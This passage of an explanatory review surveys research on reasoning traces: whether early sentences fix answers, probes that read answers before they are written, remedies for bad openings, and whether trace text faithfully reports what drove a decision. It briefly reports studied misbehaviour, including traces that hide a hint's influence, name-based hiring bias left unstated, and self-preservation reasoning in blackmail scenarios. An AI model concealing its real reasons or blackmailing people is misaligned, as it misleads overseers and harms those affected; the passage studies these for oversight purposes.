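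This limits the claim that bad openings doom a trace, but doesn't refute it. Suppose the first sentence adopts a wrong formula and raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.9. Du and colleagues would class this as a sudden climb, because the curve starts low. Several poor sentences near the start would produce a gradual climb. The categories describe how the chance rose but don't record where in the trace this happened. A response can also be bound to fail before any particular wrong answer becomes likely.

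Openings that nearly guarantee failure can be common only on questions the model often gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, at most one opening in eight can have a value of 0.2 or less, because a larger share would by itself push the failure rate above 10%.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe can predict the answer from the model's activations without cutting the trace short. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of a trace: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read the text and reported whether the text had reached an answer.

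On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the second model reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Smaller models needed more of the trace, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance.

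Some of this early accuracy comes from easy questions. If a model gets 90% of a test right, anyone with the answer key can predict 90% of its answers before it starts. A probe that picks up the model's knowledge of the right answer can succeed in the same way, whether or not the model has settled on an answer. The second model also had instructions not to work out the answer itself, which put it at a disadvantage on these easy questions.

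A probe's answer can also change after it reaches high confidence. On a question about what a print statement does in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal readings with the text step by step in nine models. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had an internal probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had yet appeared in the trace. The internal reading and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% fell into a category in which the internal reading barely changed. They interpret this as the model continuing to write after the answer has settled.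 Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category left accuracy almost unchanged. But the method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. A short answer such as "4" may also appear in the text long before the model offers it as a solution.

### Probes and steering before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning began. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions and five small instruction-tuned models, which write out steps when asked but are not reasoning models. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores were 0.99 or higher for judging social behaviour and spotting anachronisms, but 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where models often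 need the written steps.

The researchers then tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes. Adding the probe's direction flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector at right angles to it. But they added it at every token, including those of the final answer, so some flips may come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" as it gives the answer.

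An answer that can be predicted from the question can still depend on the reasoning that follows. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly in advance, yet giving the models a subtly wrong chain of reasoning changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any answers beyond the baseline. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle more of the answer while writing, but they accept that their steering method may not suit such models, and the failed intervention is consistent with either explanation.

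Jo also tried reading the car-wash responses with a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, its reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 clear readings on unrelated prompts. Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that the wrong answer is readable in advance. But the reading didn't predict which answer was coming, since it was "walk" before five of the six recommendations to drive and only 10 of the 16 to walk. It may reflect a general leaning towards walking, or just the topic.

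### Fixed by the question or by the opening

An experimenter could easily blame a response's opening for a failure that happens just as often when the model starts afresh. On the car-wash question, 194 of the 204 responses that made a recommendation wrongly said to walk. If someone kept the first sentences of one of these responses and sampled continuations, nearly all of the continuations would fail too.

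Separating the two requires several openings of the same question. If the question has fixed the answer, every opening leads to nearly the same result. If the openings fix it, each one leads to a fairly predictable result, but the results differ from one opening to another. A simple test is to draw two rollouts from each opening and count how often both are right or both are wrong, then do the same for pairs from different openings:

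| Situation | Value of the openings | Agreement, same opening (%) | Agreement, different openings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has fixed the answer | 0.95 for all | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| The openings fix most of it | 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 82 | 50 |
| The answer is still open | 0.5 for all | 50 | 50 |

The gap between the two agreement rates, divided by the largest gap possible, equals the share of the outcome's variance that the opening explains. In the second row, this share is (82 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 64%. Two rollouts from each of 500 openings would measure the first rate to within about 4 percentage points. This would take about 4 million tokens for traces as long as those Bogdan and colleagues studied, with the first 15% as the opening. Repeating the measurement with longer openings shows when the answer becomes fixed.

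Scalena and colleagues compared the confident intermediate guesses that different gpt-oss-20b traces made on the same MATH-500 question. In a typical pair of traces, 71% of the distinct guesses made by either trace appeared in both. Traces that began separately still passed through many of the same wrong answers, so the question must play a large part in producing them.

A small change to the question can also settle an answer that was previously open. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which the narrator had behaved badly, by strong community consensus. Without a hint, the model sided with the narrator 37% of the time, and 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. When the researchers added a sentence in which an expert took the narrator's side, the model did so 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step,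 which suggests that in most of them the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began.

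## What weakens or strengthens the effect of a bad opening

A model that fails after a bad opening might have failed anyway. Remedies for bad openings can help test this. If a different opening restores accuracy on the same question, the original opening caused part of the failure. But most remedies change more than the opening. They may also give the model new information or use more computation, and either can raise accuracy even when the opening did no harm.

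### Summaries from parallel traces

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* leaves the bad opening in place and adds information from parallel attempts at the same question. Its method, LeaP, pauses each trace every few thousand tokens so the model can write a summary of at most 256 tokens. A routing rule then selects summaries from other traces, usually two or four, which are inserted before the model continues. Selecting the summaries whose wording differed most from the trace's own worked best, but for the largest model a random choice did almost as well.

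For the 14-billion-parameter model, LeaP reduced the drop after a wrong opening from 19.88 to 7.81 points. In one example, the problem is to find the largest number that is always below a certain squared length. This requires a lower limit, but the fixed opening tries to find an upper limit. Continuing alone, the model answers 80. With LeaP, it reads a summary from another trace that gives 480, checks this against its own work and answers correctly. The other traces had continued from the same opening, so the help came from the model's other attempts to recover.

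LeaP helps about as much when the opening isn't bad. These are the 14B model's scores on AIME 2024 questions:

| Start of the trace | Without LeaP (%) | With LeaP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong openings, 30% of average length | 28.75 | 41.88 | 13.1 |
| No fixed opening, best LeaP setting | 64.47 | 77.29 | 12.8 |
| Correct openings, 15% of average length | 74.38 | 87.50 | 13.1 |

The rows cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that LeaP improves accuracy generally rather than specifically correcting bad openings. If both drops are measured from the model's accuracy without LeaP, a uniform gain of 13 points would by itself shrink a 20-point drop to about 7. A smaller drop would show that openings matter less under LeaP only if it were measured from LeaP's own accuracy from a fresh start.

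Much of LeaP's gain in mathematics probably comes from pooling several attempts. Its traces are about as long as ordinary ones, but each answer draws on the work in several of them. A majority vote over independent traces also pools attempts. With a vote over 32 traces, the 14B model scores 80.0% on AIME 2024 without LeaP and 83.3% with it, a difference of one question. LeaP helps more on graduate-level science questions, where it raises the accuracy of the vote from 55.1% to 59.6%.

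### Discarding weak first steps

Liao and colleagues sample 64 openings of 512 tokens and score them with a reward model, a separate network trained to judge steps in mathematical solutions. The reasoning model finishes only the 16 highest-scoring openings, and a majority vote decides the answer. Across six models, average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within 1.1 points of a vote over 64 complete traces, while using 27% to 29% as many tokens.

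Most of that saving comes from voting over fewer traces, whatever the quality of their openings. A vote over 16 randomly chosen traces uses 25% as much compute as a vote over 64 and loses only 1.7 to 2.5 points. The benefit of selection is better measured against those 16 random traces, and it is 0.9 to 3.3 points.

This is fairly clean evidence that openings differ in value. The reward model brings in outside knowledge, but it can affect the answer only through the choice of opening. However, the evidence is thin. Three of the four benchmarks have 30 questions each, so one question moves the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. On the fourth, which has 198 science questions, selection changed accuracy by −0.3 to +1.0 points. The reward model's training in mathematics may explain the weaker result there.

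A small gain from selection doesn't mean that openings matter little, because the reward model may not score the better ones higher, and an improvement that doesn't change the winning answer won't show up in a vote. Selection worked less well with openings of 256 tokens, and Liao and colleagues attribute this to the openings having too little reasoning to judge.

### Cutting back to before the wrong commitment

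*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, from January 2026, tests the removal of bad text more directly. It defines a trap as the earliest passage where the model commits to a wrong assumption that restricts the later reasoning. A language model with access to the correct answers marked traps in a large set of traces, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these marks to find traps in new ones. They then cut traces at three kinds of position and sampled the same number of continuations from each:

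| Model size | Correct after cutting before the trap (%) | After cutting at a later self-check (%) | After cutting at a random point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 8B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| 20B | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Cutting before the trap succeeded 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as keeping it and continuing from a self-check. The continuations received no hint and had the same sampling budget, so the removed text must have lowered the chance of success. But the cut also removes everything between the trap and the self-check, and in a failed trace an earlier cut tends to do better wherever the mistake is. Random cuts are a poor control for this because many fall late in the trace, while 44% of traps come in the first fifth, so a fresh start from the question would be a better control. Over 80% of continuations still failed after the trap was removed, so the marked passage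 was rarely the only obstacle.

Some of the marks are wrong. In 406 of 4,680 traces, the labelling model marked a trap with no later escape, although the trace ended in the correct answer. The researchers removed these traces before training the detector.

The full method, Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart, also predicts the chance that a trace will recover without help. If that chance is at least 60%, the method lets the trace continue. Otherwise it restarts from before the trap, and if the chance is 10% or less, it also raises the temperature or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for the 4B model, 4.6 for the 8B and 1.5 for the 20B, but fell by 1.4 for the 120B. The restarts increased token use by 31%.

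Restarts helped only when they were selective. On four of the benchmarks, the 20B model averaged 71.5% with no restarts, 69.1% with a restart at every detected trap, and 73.9% with the full method. Restarting at every trap lowered accuracy, probably because some flagged traces were heading for the right answer. The full method's gain therefore depends partly on new information, a prediction of which traces will fail. Restarting those traces from the question might work just as well.

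In the same study, when the model continued from points after the trap, it recovered 16% to 20% of the time if the trap was in the first fifth of the trace and 10% to 11% if it was in the last fifth. This is evidence against the idea that early mistakes are the hardest to undo. The researchers suggest that an early trap leaves more room for correction.

### The start of an expert's solution

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) supply a good opening instead of removing a bad one. They took problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and replaced the variable names with long phrases or random strings. Each of four models then retried problems it had solved in the original form but failed after the renaming. It started from the problem alone, the beginning of an expert's solution, or the beginning of its own correct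 solution to the original, with the new names substituted. Both openings stopped at the first equation, and a filter cut them before any statement of the result.

In the 87 cases where the two openings had similar lengths, the models succeeded 48.3% of the time with the expert's opening and 33.3% with their own. Across all 409 cases, the rates were 39.6% and 30.1%. A second attempt with no opening succeeded 23% to 27% of the time, depending on the type of renaming. The advantage of a model's own opening over none was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

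The gain comes from added information. The experiment removes no bad text, because both openings come from correct solutions and the failed attempt is never in the context. In 12 cases the researchers read closely, the expert's opening often gave the general form of the answer or included a choice, such as a coordinate system, that was missing from the model's own opening. The result shows that a good opening can make an attempt succeed, but not that a bad opening caused the original failure. The researchers also put the openings in the prompt rather than in the model's own trace.

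Hao, Zhai and Wan conclude that expert openings don't rescue failures on a second kind of rewritten problem, which keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting and the answer. The success rate on these problems rose from 15.8% to 23.3%, which was not significant (p = 0.08). But that test was much smaller, with only 21 cases that had different outcomes with and without the expert's opening. Of these, 15 (71%) succeeded only with the opening, compared with 90 of 118 (76%) for the renamed problems, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of problem is weak.

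The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, did better with its own openings than with an expert's for every type of renaming, succeeding in 34 of 82 cases compared with 24 of 76. The researchers suggest that it continues its own simpler prose more easily.

### Training that narrows the first move

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, investigate where in a solution this training reduces variety. Their August 2026 study uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one solution starts with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could group solutions by their first number and operator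 and split the chance of success into two parts:

P(solve by starting with b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly | start with b)

Between steps 50 and 275 of training, Qwen2.5-3B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that the step-25 checkpoint and the final one assigned to the same valid solutions. The log probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operator, but by only 0.28 per token after it.

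The final model could still finish solutions that it no longer started on its own. When the researchers supplied a workable first number and operator, it completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the supplied move. Some of this twelvefold rise was inevitable, because supplying a start makes solutions with that start more common. The introductory text in this test also seems to have hurt the model, which solved only 6.0% of puzzles by any route without a supplied move. A better comparison is with step 50, when the model completed such solutions from supplied moves only 11.3% of the time, which suggests that training improved the later steps while narrowing the model's choice of first step.

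Zhou and Li also tested 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 but that the final model no longer solved. They inserted workable first moves into the final model's failed traces, leaving the failed text in its context, and it then completed a solution of the supplied kind 17.6% of the time. These models could get past a bad opening without deleting it, but they needed outside information about which first moves could work.

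The training method helps to explain the narrowing, since it learns only from solutions the model samples. In a simplified version that Zhou and Li analyze, the push on a first move b is

q_b × (μ_b − μ̄)

where q_b is the probability of choosing the move, μ_b is the success rate after it, and μ̄ is the average success rate. If two moves are equally far above average, one that the model chooses 50% of the time gets 50 times the push of one it chooses 1% of the time. An early preference therefore tends to reinforce itself.

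Narrow openings also make it harder to tell why a model failed. If a model makes the same poor first move in every attempt, all its attempts fail alike, and comparing them only with each other would make the question look too hard. Giving the model a different first move can show that it is able to answer the question. Exchanging summaries and discarding weak openings would also help less, since both rely on differences between attempts.

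### Training on failed openings

Kim and colleagues use failed openings as training material. Reinforcement learning stalls on easy questions because almost every attempt succeeds, and it learns from the contrast between successes and failures. The learning signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This expression equals 0.22 at p = 0.95 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. For 2,147 questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B nearly always solved, they took one rare wrong response each and cut it at the point from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. Training then started from these openings and rewarded continuations that reached the right answer. A version that needed less compute cut every wrong response halfway through.

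Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions reached only 40.7%, but ordinary training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty questions reached 44.0%, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the model got better at recovering from mistakes.

The recovery test described earlier used 131 questions and openings covering 10% to 90% of a response. The table shows the results for the 30% openings. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, is the gap between correct and wrong openings, which estimates the share of the variance fixed by the opening.

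| Training | After wrong openings (%) | No fixed opening (%) | After correct openings (%) | Share fixed by the opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.3 | 50.3 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Ordinary, same easy questions | 38.8 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 30 |
| Ordinary, medium-difficulty questions | 36.2 | 53.1 | 72.2 | 36 |
| Failed openings, cut at about 50% success | 46.9 | 53.4 | 65.5 | 19 |
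| Failed openings, cut halfway | 49.6 | 52.9 | 65.2 | 16 |

Training on failed openings roughly halved the share. The smaller benefit from correct openings is largely the same change, because the drop and the gain both depend on how much the openings vary in value. Kim and colleagues instead describe it as a mild trade-off.

Each model continued its own wrong responses, so the test doesn't show whether the trained models became better at repairing mistakes or simply wrote openings that committed them to less. Giving every model the same wrong openings would separate the two explanations. The difference between the untrained model's 12.0-point drop and the 6.5-point drop in the fourth row is also only about two standard errors, though the advantage persisted at other opening lengths.

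### Architecture or training

A bad opening can affect what follows because the architecture doesn't let the model delete it, but the architecture doesn't determine how large the effect is. A model could learn to write "start again" after a doubtful opening and then solve the problem as if from the beginning, wasting only the tokens it had already generated.

The recovery test suggests that training strongly influences how much a bad opening matters. Its five models share an architecture and starting weights, yet the estimated share of the outcome fixed by the opening ranges from 16% to 36%. The models with the lowest and highest shares had almost the same accuracy without a fixed opening, so general ability doesn't explain the difference between them.

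Training also affects how varied the openings are. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples with several solutions to each puzzle. The trained model found 70.9% of the valid solutions, compared with 26.8% for a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower (33.3% versus 42.9%). Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss of variety. In the OLMo-3 7B series, the final reinforcement-learning stage, which followed two other training stages, raised accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3% and only slightly reduced the variety of first calculations.

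None of these experiments varied the architecture while holding the training constant, so they can't show how much the architecture contributes. The evidence about recovery also comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model working on mathematics. The 120B model lost accuracy under adaptive restarts, so remedies for small models may not carry over to large ones.

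## How far a reader can trust the text of a trace

People who read a trace to learn why a model gave its answer usually assume that the sentences affected the answer and accurately describe what affected it, but either assumption can be true without the other.

Suppose a model is asked for 47 + 38, with a note that a professor thinks the answer is 75. The model writes "7 + 8 = 15. Write 5. 4 + 3 = 7" and answers 75. The last sum influenced the answer, because a model that has written it will nearly always finish with 75. But if the model left out the carry because of the note, the trace omits the real reason. Another model may have memorized the sum and answer 85 whatever it writes, in which case its column addition has no influence on the answer, even if every step is correct.

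A truthful sentence can lack influence too. Researchers often test honesty by putting a hint in the prompt and counting a response as faithful if it follows the hint and mentions it. Du and colleagues used stories in which an expert took the narrator's side. A response could mention the expert and still contain no step that changed the likely answer, because the prompt had already determined it. The self-preservation sentences in blackmail traces also read like motives but hardly affected the decision. Models often keep reasoning after their answer has stopped changing.

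### Judging importance from the wording

The two self-checks in Du and colleagues' geometry trace look almost the same. Step 220 reads "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and step 305 reads "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Only step 305 changed the likely answer, by uncovering a sign error. It is more specific, but neither sentence shows whether the suspected error exists.

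To find out how much the text reveals in general, Du and colleagues asked four language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters to rate every step of other responses, from −1 to 1, for its effect on the probability of the final answer. They also gave the same four models an added output that predicts a prefix's value, and trained these critics on 80% of the problems in five mathematics sets. The tests used the remaining 20% and a separate competition, AMC 23.

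Du and colleagues scored each judge's ranking of steps by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of steps so far that were consequential, averaged as one works down the ranking from the top. A step counts as consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1. A random ranking scores about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling by ranking steps with half the rollouts and checking the ranking against labels from the other half.

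Larger judges beat a random ranking, but the best one scored only a ninth of the ceiling on the five sets and a sixth of it on AMC 23. The critics did much better on wrong responses than on correct ones. These are their results on the held-out problems from the five sets:

| Measure | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
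| Consequential steps among the top 0.5% | 8–16% | 55–60% |

Someone who checked the 50 steps that the critics ranked highest out of 10,000 would find about 28 to 30 consequential steps in wrong responses, but only 4 to 8 in correct ones. Larger critics were hardly better than the smallest.

The critic may have done well on this model's wrong responses partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, and a critic can learn to flag such steps without following the argument. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the idea that solves a problem.

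The judges' task was also harder than the one most readers attempt. A step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which a single trace doesn't show. A reader may be able to tell which steps an argument needs, but a necessary step has almost no advantage if the model was nearly certain to write it.

### Reasoning written under a hidden hint

Macar and colleagues studied traces that don't mention a known influence on the model's answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

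They then moved the reasoning to a prompt without the hint:

1. Cut the trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end.
2. Place each piece after the original question, with the hint removed.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from each piece, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

With the hint removed, the hinted answer became more common as the researchers kept more of the trace. This suggests the hint had not produced plainly bad reasoning, which the model should have corrected. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

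The experiment shows that the text alone can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions, but it is weaker evidence about how the hint works. Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the probability of a trace's own final answer has to approach 1 by the end, with or without a hint. Du and colleagues' value curves show that gradual rises are also common without hints. Repeating the experiment with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint.

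Macar and colleagues also argue that hinted reasoning is mostly genuine, though biased, rather than an excuse for an answer the model has already chosen. One of their reasons is that such hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. But those failures are weak evidence about the traces in which the hint worked, and the experiment included only those traces.

### Why no single sentence gives the hint away

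If a hint works through many small changes, the model could easily have written each biased sentence without the hint. Suppose a hint raises the probability of answer B from 20% to 45% through 25 choices that contribute one percentage point each. Detecting a one-point change near 50% would take about 39,000 rollouts on each side of a sentence, by the formula Du and colleagues use. The bias is even harder to detect from the text alone, because every sentence may be true and relevant.

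Some of the influence may also consist of words the model left out, such as "Wait", which a reader can't see in the text. Suppose "Wait" appears an average of 10 times in unhinted traces and 7 times in hinted ones, with ordinary chance variation. A trace with exactly 7 is then only 1.7 times as likely to come from a hinted prompt as from an unhinted one. But comparing about 15 traces of each kind would detect the difference in averages about 80% of the time. A monitor that searches each trace for a lie could therefore miss an influence that is easy to find by comparing groups of traces.

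### The same résumé under different names

Macar and colleagues made such a comparison with hiring decisions, asking Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Ethnicity and gender almost never appear as reasons in the model's traces, so reading them one at a time wouldn't reveal a bias. The researchers chose eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with an average interview rate of 46.3%.

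They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sampled one continuation from every sentence. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped similar sentences across traces. One continuation gives almost no information about a particular sentence's effect, but a group that appears in 200 traces has 200 continuations from before the sentence and 200 from after it, enough to estimate the group's average effect with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

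Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. Remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often reduced it too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already led to that decision. Ranking sentences by how often they accompany rejections would have put this one near the top.

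The name affected which arguments the model wrote. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be more common for one group of names, matching the direction of bias found in earlier studies. The correlation between a sentence group's effect and the difference in its frequency for Black female and White male names was modest, at 0.25.

A separate regression estimated what share of the gap in decisions between those names the sentences could explain. The share averaged 77.5%, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. This figure probably overstates the influence of the arguments, because the regression didn't use the resampled continuations. If one of its 16 sentence groups contains statements of the verdict, that group will seem to explain the decision even if it had no effect. The percentage is also unstable when the gap is small. If the name changes the interview rate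 by 2 percentage points, an error of 1 point in the part attributed to sentences shifts the result by 50 percentage points.

### Mapping many traces of one question

Global analysis of chains of thought takes the comparison further by mapping all the traces of one question. A program splits perhaps 1,000 traces into short pieces and groups pieces with the same meaning. Each group becomes a point on the map, and each trace becomes a path between points. A researcher can then see which paths are common and which tend to end in a wrong answer.

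On the hexadecimal question, for example, such a map can separate traces that convert the number to decimal from those that write each digit in binary and drop the leading zero. Many traces switch between the two methods several times. Someone who read only one trace might mistake its first switch for a turning point, when the model routinely switches.

The map depends on how the program groups sentences. If it merges any two similar sentences, a long chain of small differences can put unrelated ideas in the same group. The map also shows only associations between paths and outcomes. A path that often ends in failure may cause the failure, or the model may take it when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Resampling before and after the point where the paths divide can distinguish these two cases.

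### Regenerating the end of a trace

A reader with one trace can regenerate its ending and see whether the answer stays the same. When Iwase and colleagues regenerated the last quarter of each trace, correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The gap ranged from 7 to 60 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science questions, correct answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%.

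At those rates, one new ending gives some evidence about whether an answer is correct but doesn't settle it. Suppose a third of the model's answers to a question are correct. The chance that the original answer is correct rises to about 60% if the new ending gives the same answer, and falls to about 18% if it gives a different one.

Differences in how often a model gives each answer can explain part of this asymmetry, without any special property of correct reasoning. Suppose half of a model's responses give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among five wrong ones. If each regenerated answer were a fresh draw that ignored the trace, the correct answer would return 50% of the time and each wrong answer 10%.

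That can't explain everything, because agreement between fresh draws would simply favour the answer that was already most common. Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers that returned, which improved on an ordinary majority vote. With Ministral3-14B, the weighted vote did better on three of the four question sets for the same number of tokens. The original traces therefore contained useful information not captured by a plain count of answers. The researchers don't claim to know why correct traces are more stable.

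A stable answer doesn't indicate whether the trace is honest, because a hint that remains in the prompt can push the model towards the same wrong answer each time it regenerates the ending. The method works less well on very hard questions, where wrong answers can be stable too.

### What outsiders can test on current models

Most of these tests require the original trace and the ability to continue it from a chosen point. As of late 2026, the main American developers don't offer both for their leading models.

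Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but current models show no reasoning by default. Outsiders also can't choose an opening for the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says both models reject requests that supply the start of a response. By default, they also return an error if a developer changes earlier messages and then sends the encrypted reasoning back.

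OpenAI doesn't show reasoning tokens through its API. Developers can pass stored reasoning back to the model, but it stays encrypted. Google returns only summaries and encrypted reasoning for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models.

A summary is a poor substitute for a trace in these experiments. It may merge several steps or leave out a false start, and the model didn't use it to solve the problem, so deleting a sentence from it can't show what the original sentence did. People without access to the trace can still change one fact in the prompt, sample many responses to each version and compare the answers, as in the résumé study. This can reveal an influence that is missing from the model's text, but not the steps by which it affected the answer.

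The published measurements therefore come mostly from models with downloadable weights, many of them small. The main judge results concern responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the hint study used one 14-billion-parameter model, and the résumé study used one 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the questions have answers that a program can check, so hundreds of rollouts are easy to sort. Advice, essays and long projects have no fixed set of outcomes to sort by. For the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues had another model sort the responses into six kinds, so sorting errors could affect the results.

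It is hard to predict how the findings will change with stronger models. Du and colleagues found that larger models were more often likely to succeed from the first step, which leaves less room for the text to affect the outcome. But stronger models are also given harder tasks, and a model may need to write down intermediate results to solve them. Macar and colleagues expect the text to match the underlying computation more closely on such tasks. A test on the particular model and task is better evidence than either trend.

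### Testing a claim about why a model acted

Suppose someone claims that a model rejected a candidate because it wrote that she was overqualified. The following steps test that claim:

1. **Get the original trace.** Record the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. If only a summary is available, skip to step 5, and don't make claims about the effect of individual sentences.
2. **Check whether the decision was open.** Draw 100 responses to the same prompt. If the model rejects the candidate in 98 of them, including most of those that never call her overqualified, the sentence was probably unnecessary. If the decisions vary, continue.
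3. **Measure the sentence's effect.** Draw 200 rollouts from just before the sentence and 200 from just after it. Then compare the sentence with replacements of different meaning that the model writes at the same point. The first comparison shows whether the chance of rejection rose at that sentence, and the second shows how much depended on writing it. Attention weights can suggest which sentences to test, but they agree too weakly with resampling to replace this step.
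4. **Check whether the sentence only announces the decision.** A verdict that was already certain will show little change in step 3. If the model repeats the idea later, cut the trace where the idea returns and redraw from there until it stays away. If the rejection rate stays the same, the idea wasn't needed from that point on.
5. **Change the fact that the sentence gives as a reason.** Remove the senior job from the résumé and draw new responses. If the explanation is truthful, the model should call the candidate overqualified less often and reject her less often. If only the wording changes, the stated reason probably didn't drive the decision.
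6. **Change facts that the trace doesn't mention.** Restore the job and change only the candidate's name, with at least 400 responses for each version to detect a difference of 10 points. If the new name makes the model write "overqualified" less often and grant more interviews, the sentence may have influenced the decision while hiding part of the reason for it.
7. **Repeat the test before making a general claim.** One trace can support a statement about that response. A claim about how the model treats candidates needs other traces, résumés and jobs, chosen before anyone sees the results.

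Steps 3 and 4 provide evidence of influence, and steps 5 and 6 test whether the explanation is truthful. If only steps 3 and 4 succeed, a reader could conclude that calling this candidate overqualified lowered her chance of an interview from, say, 50% to 30%, but would not know why the model called her overqualified.
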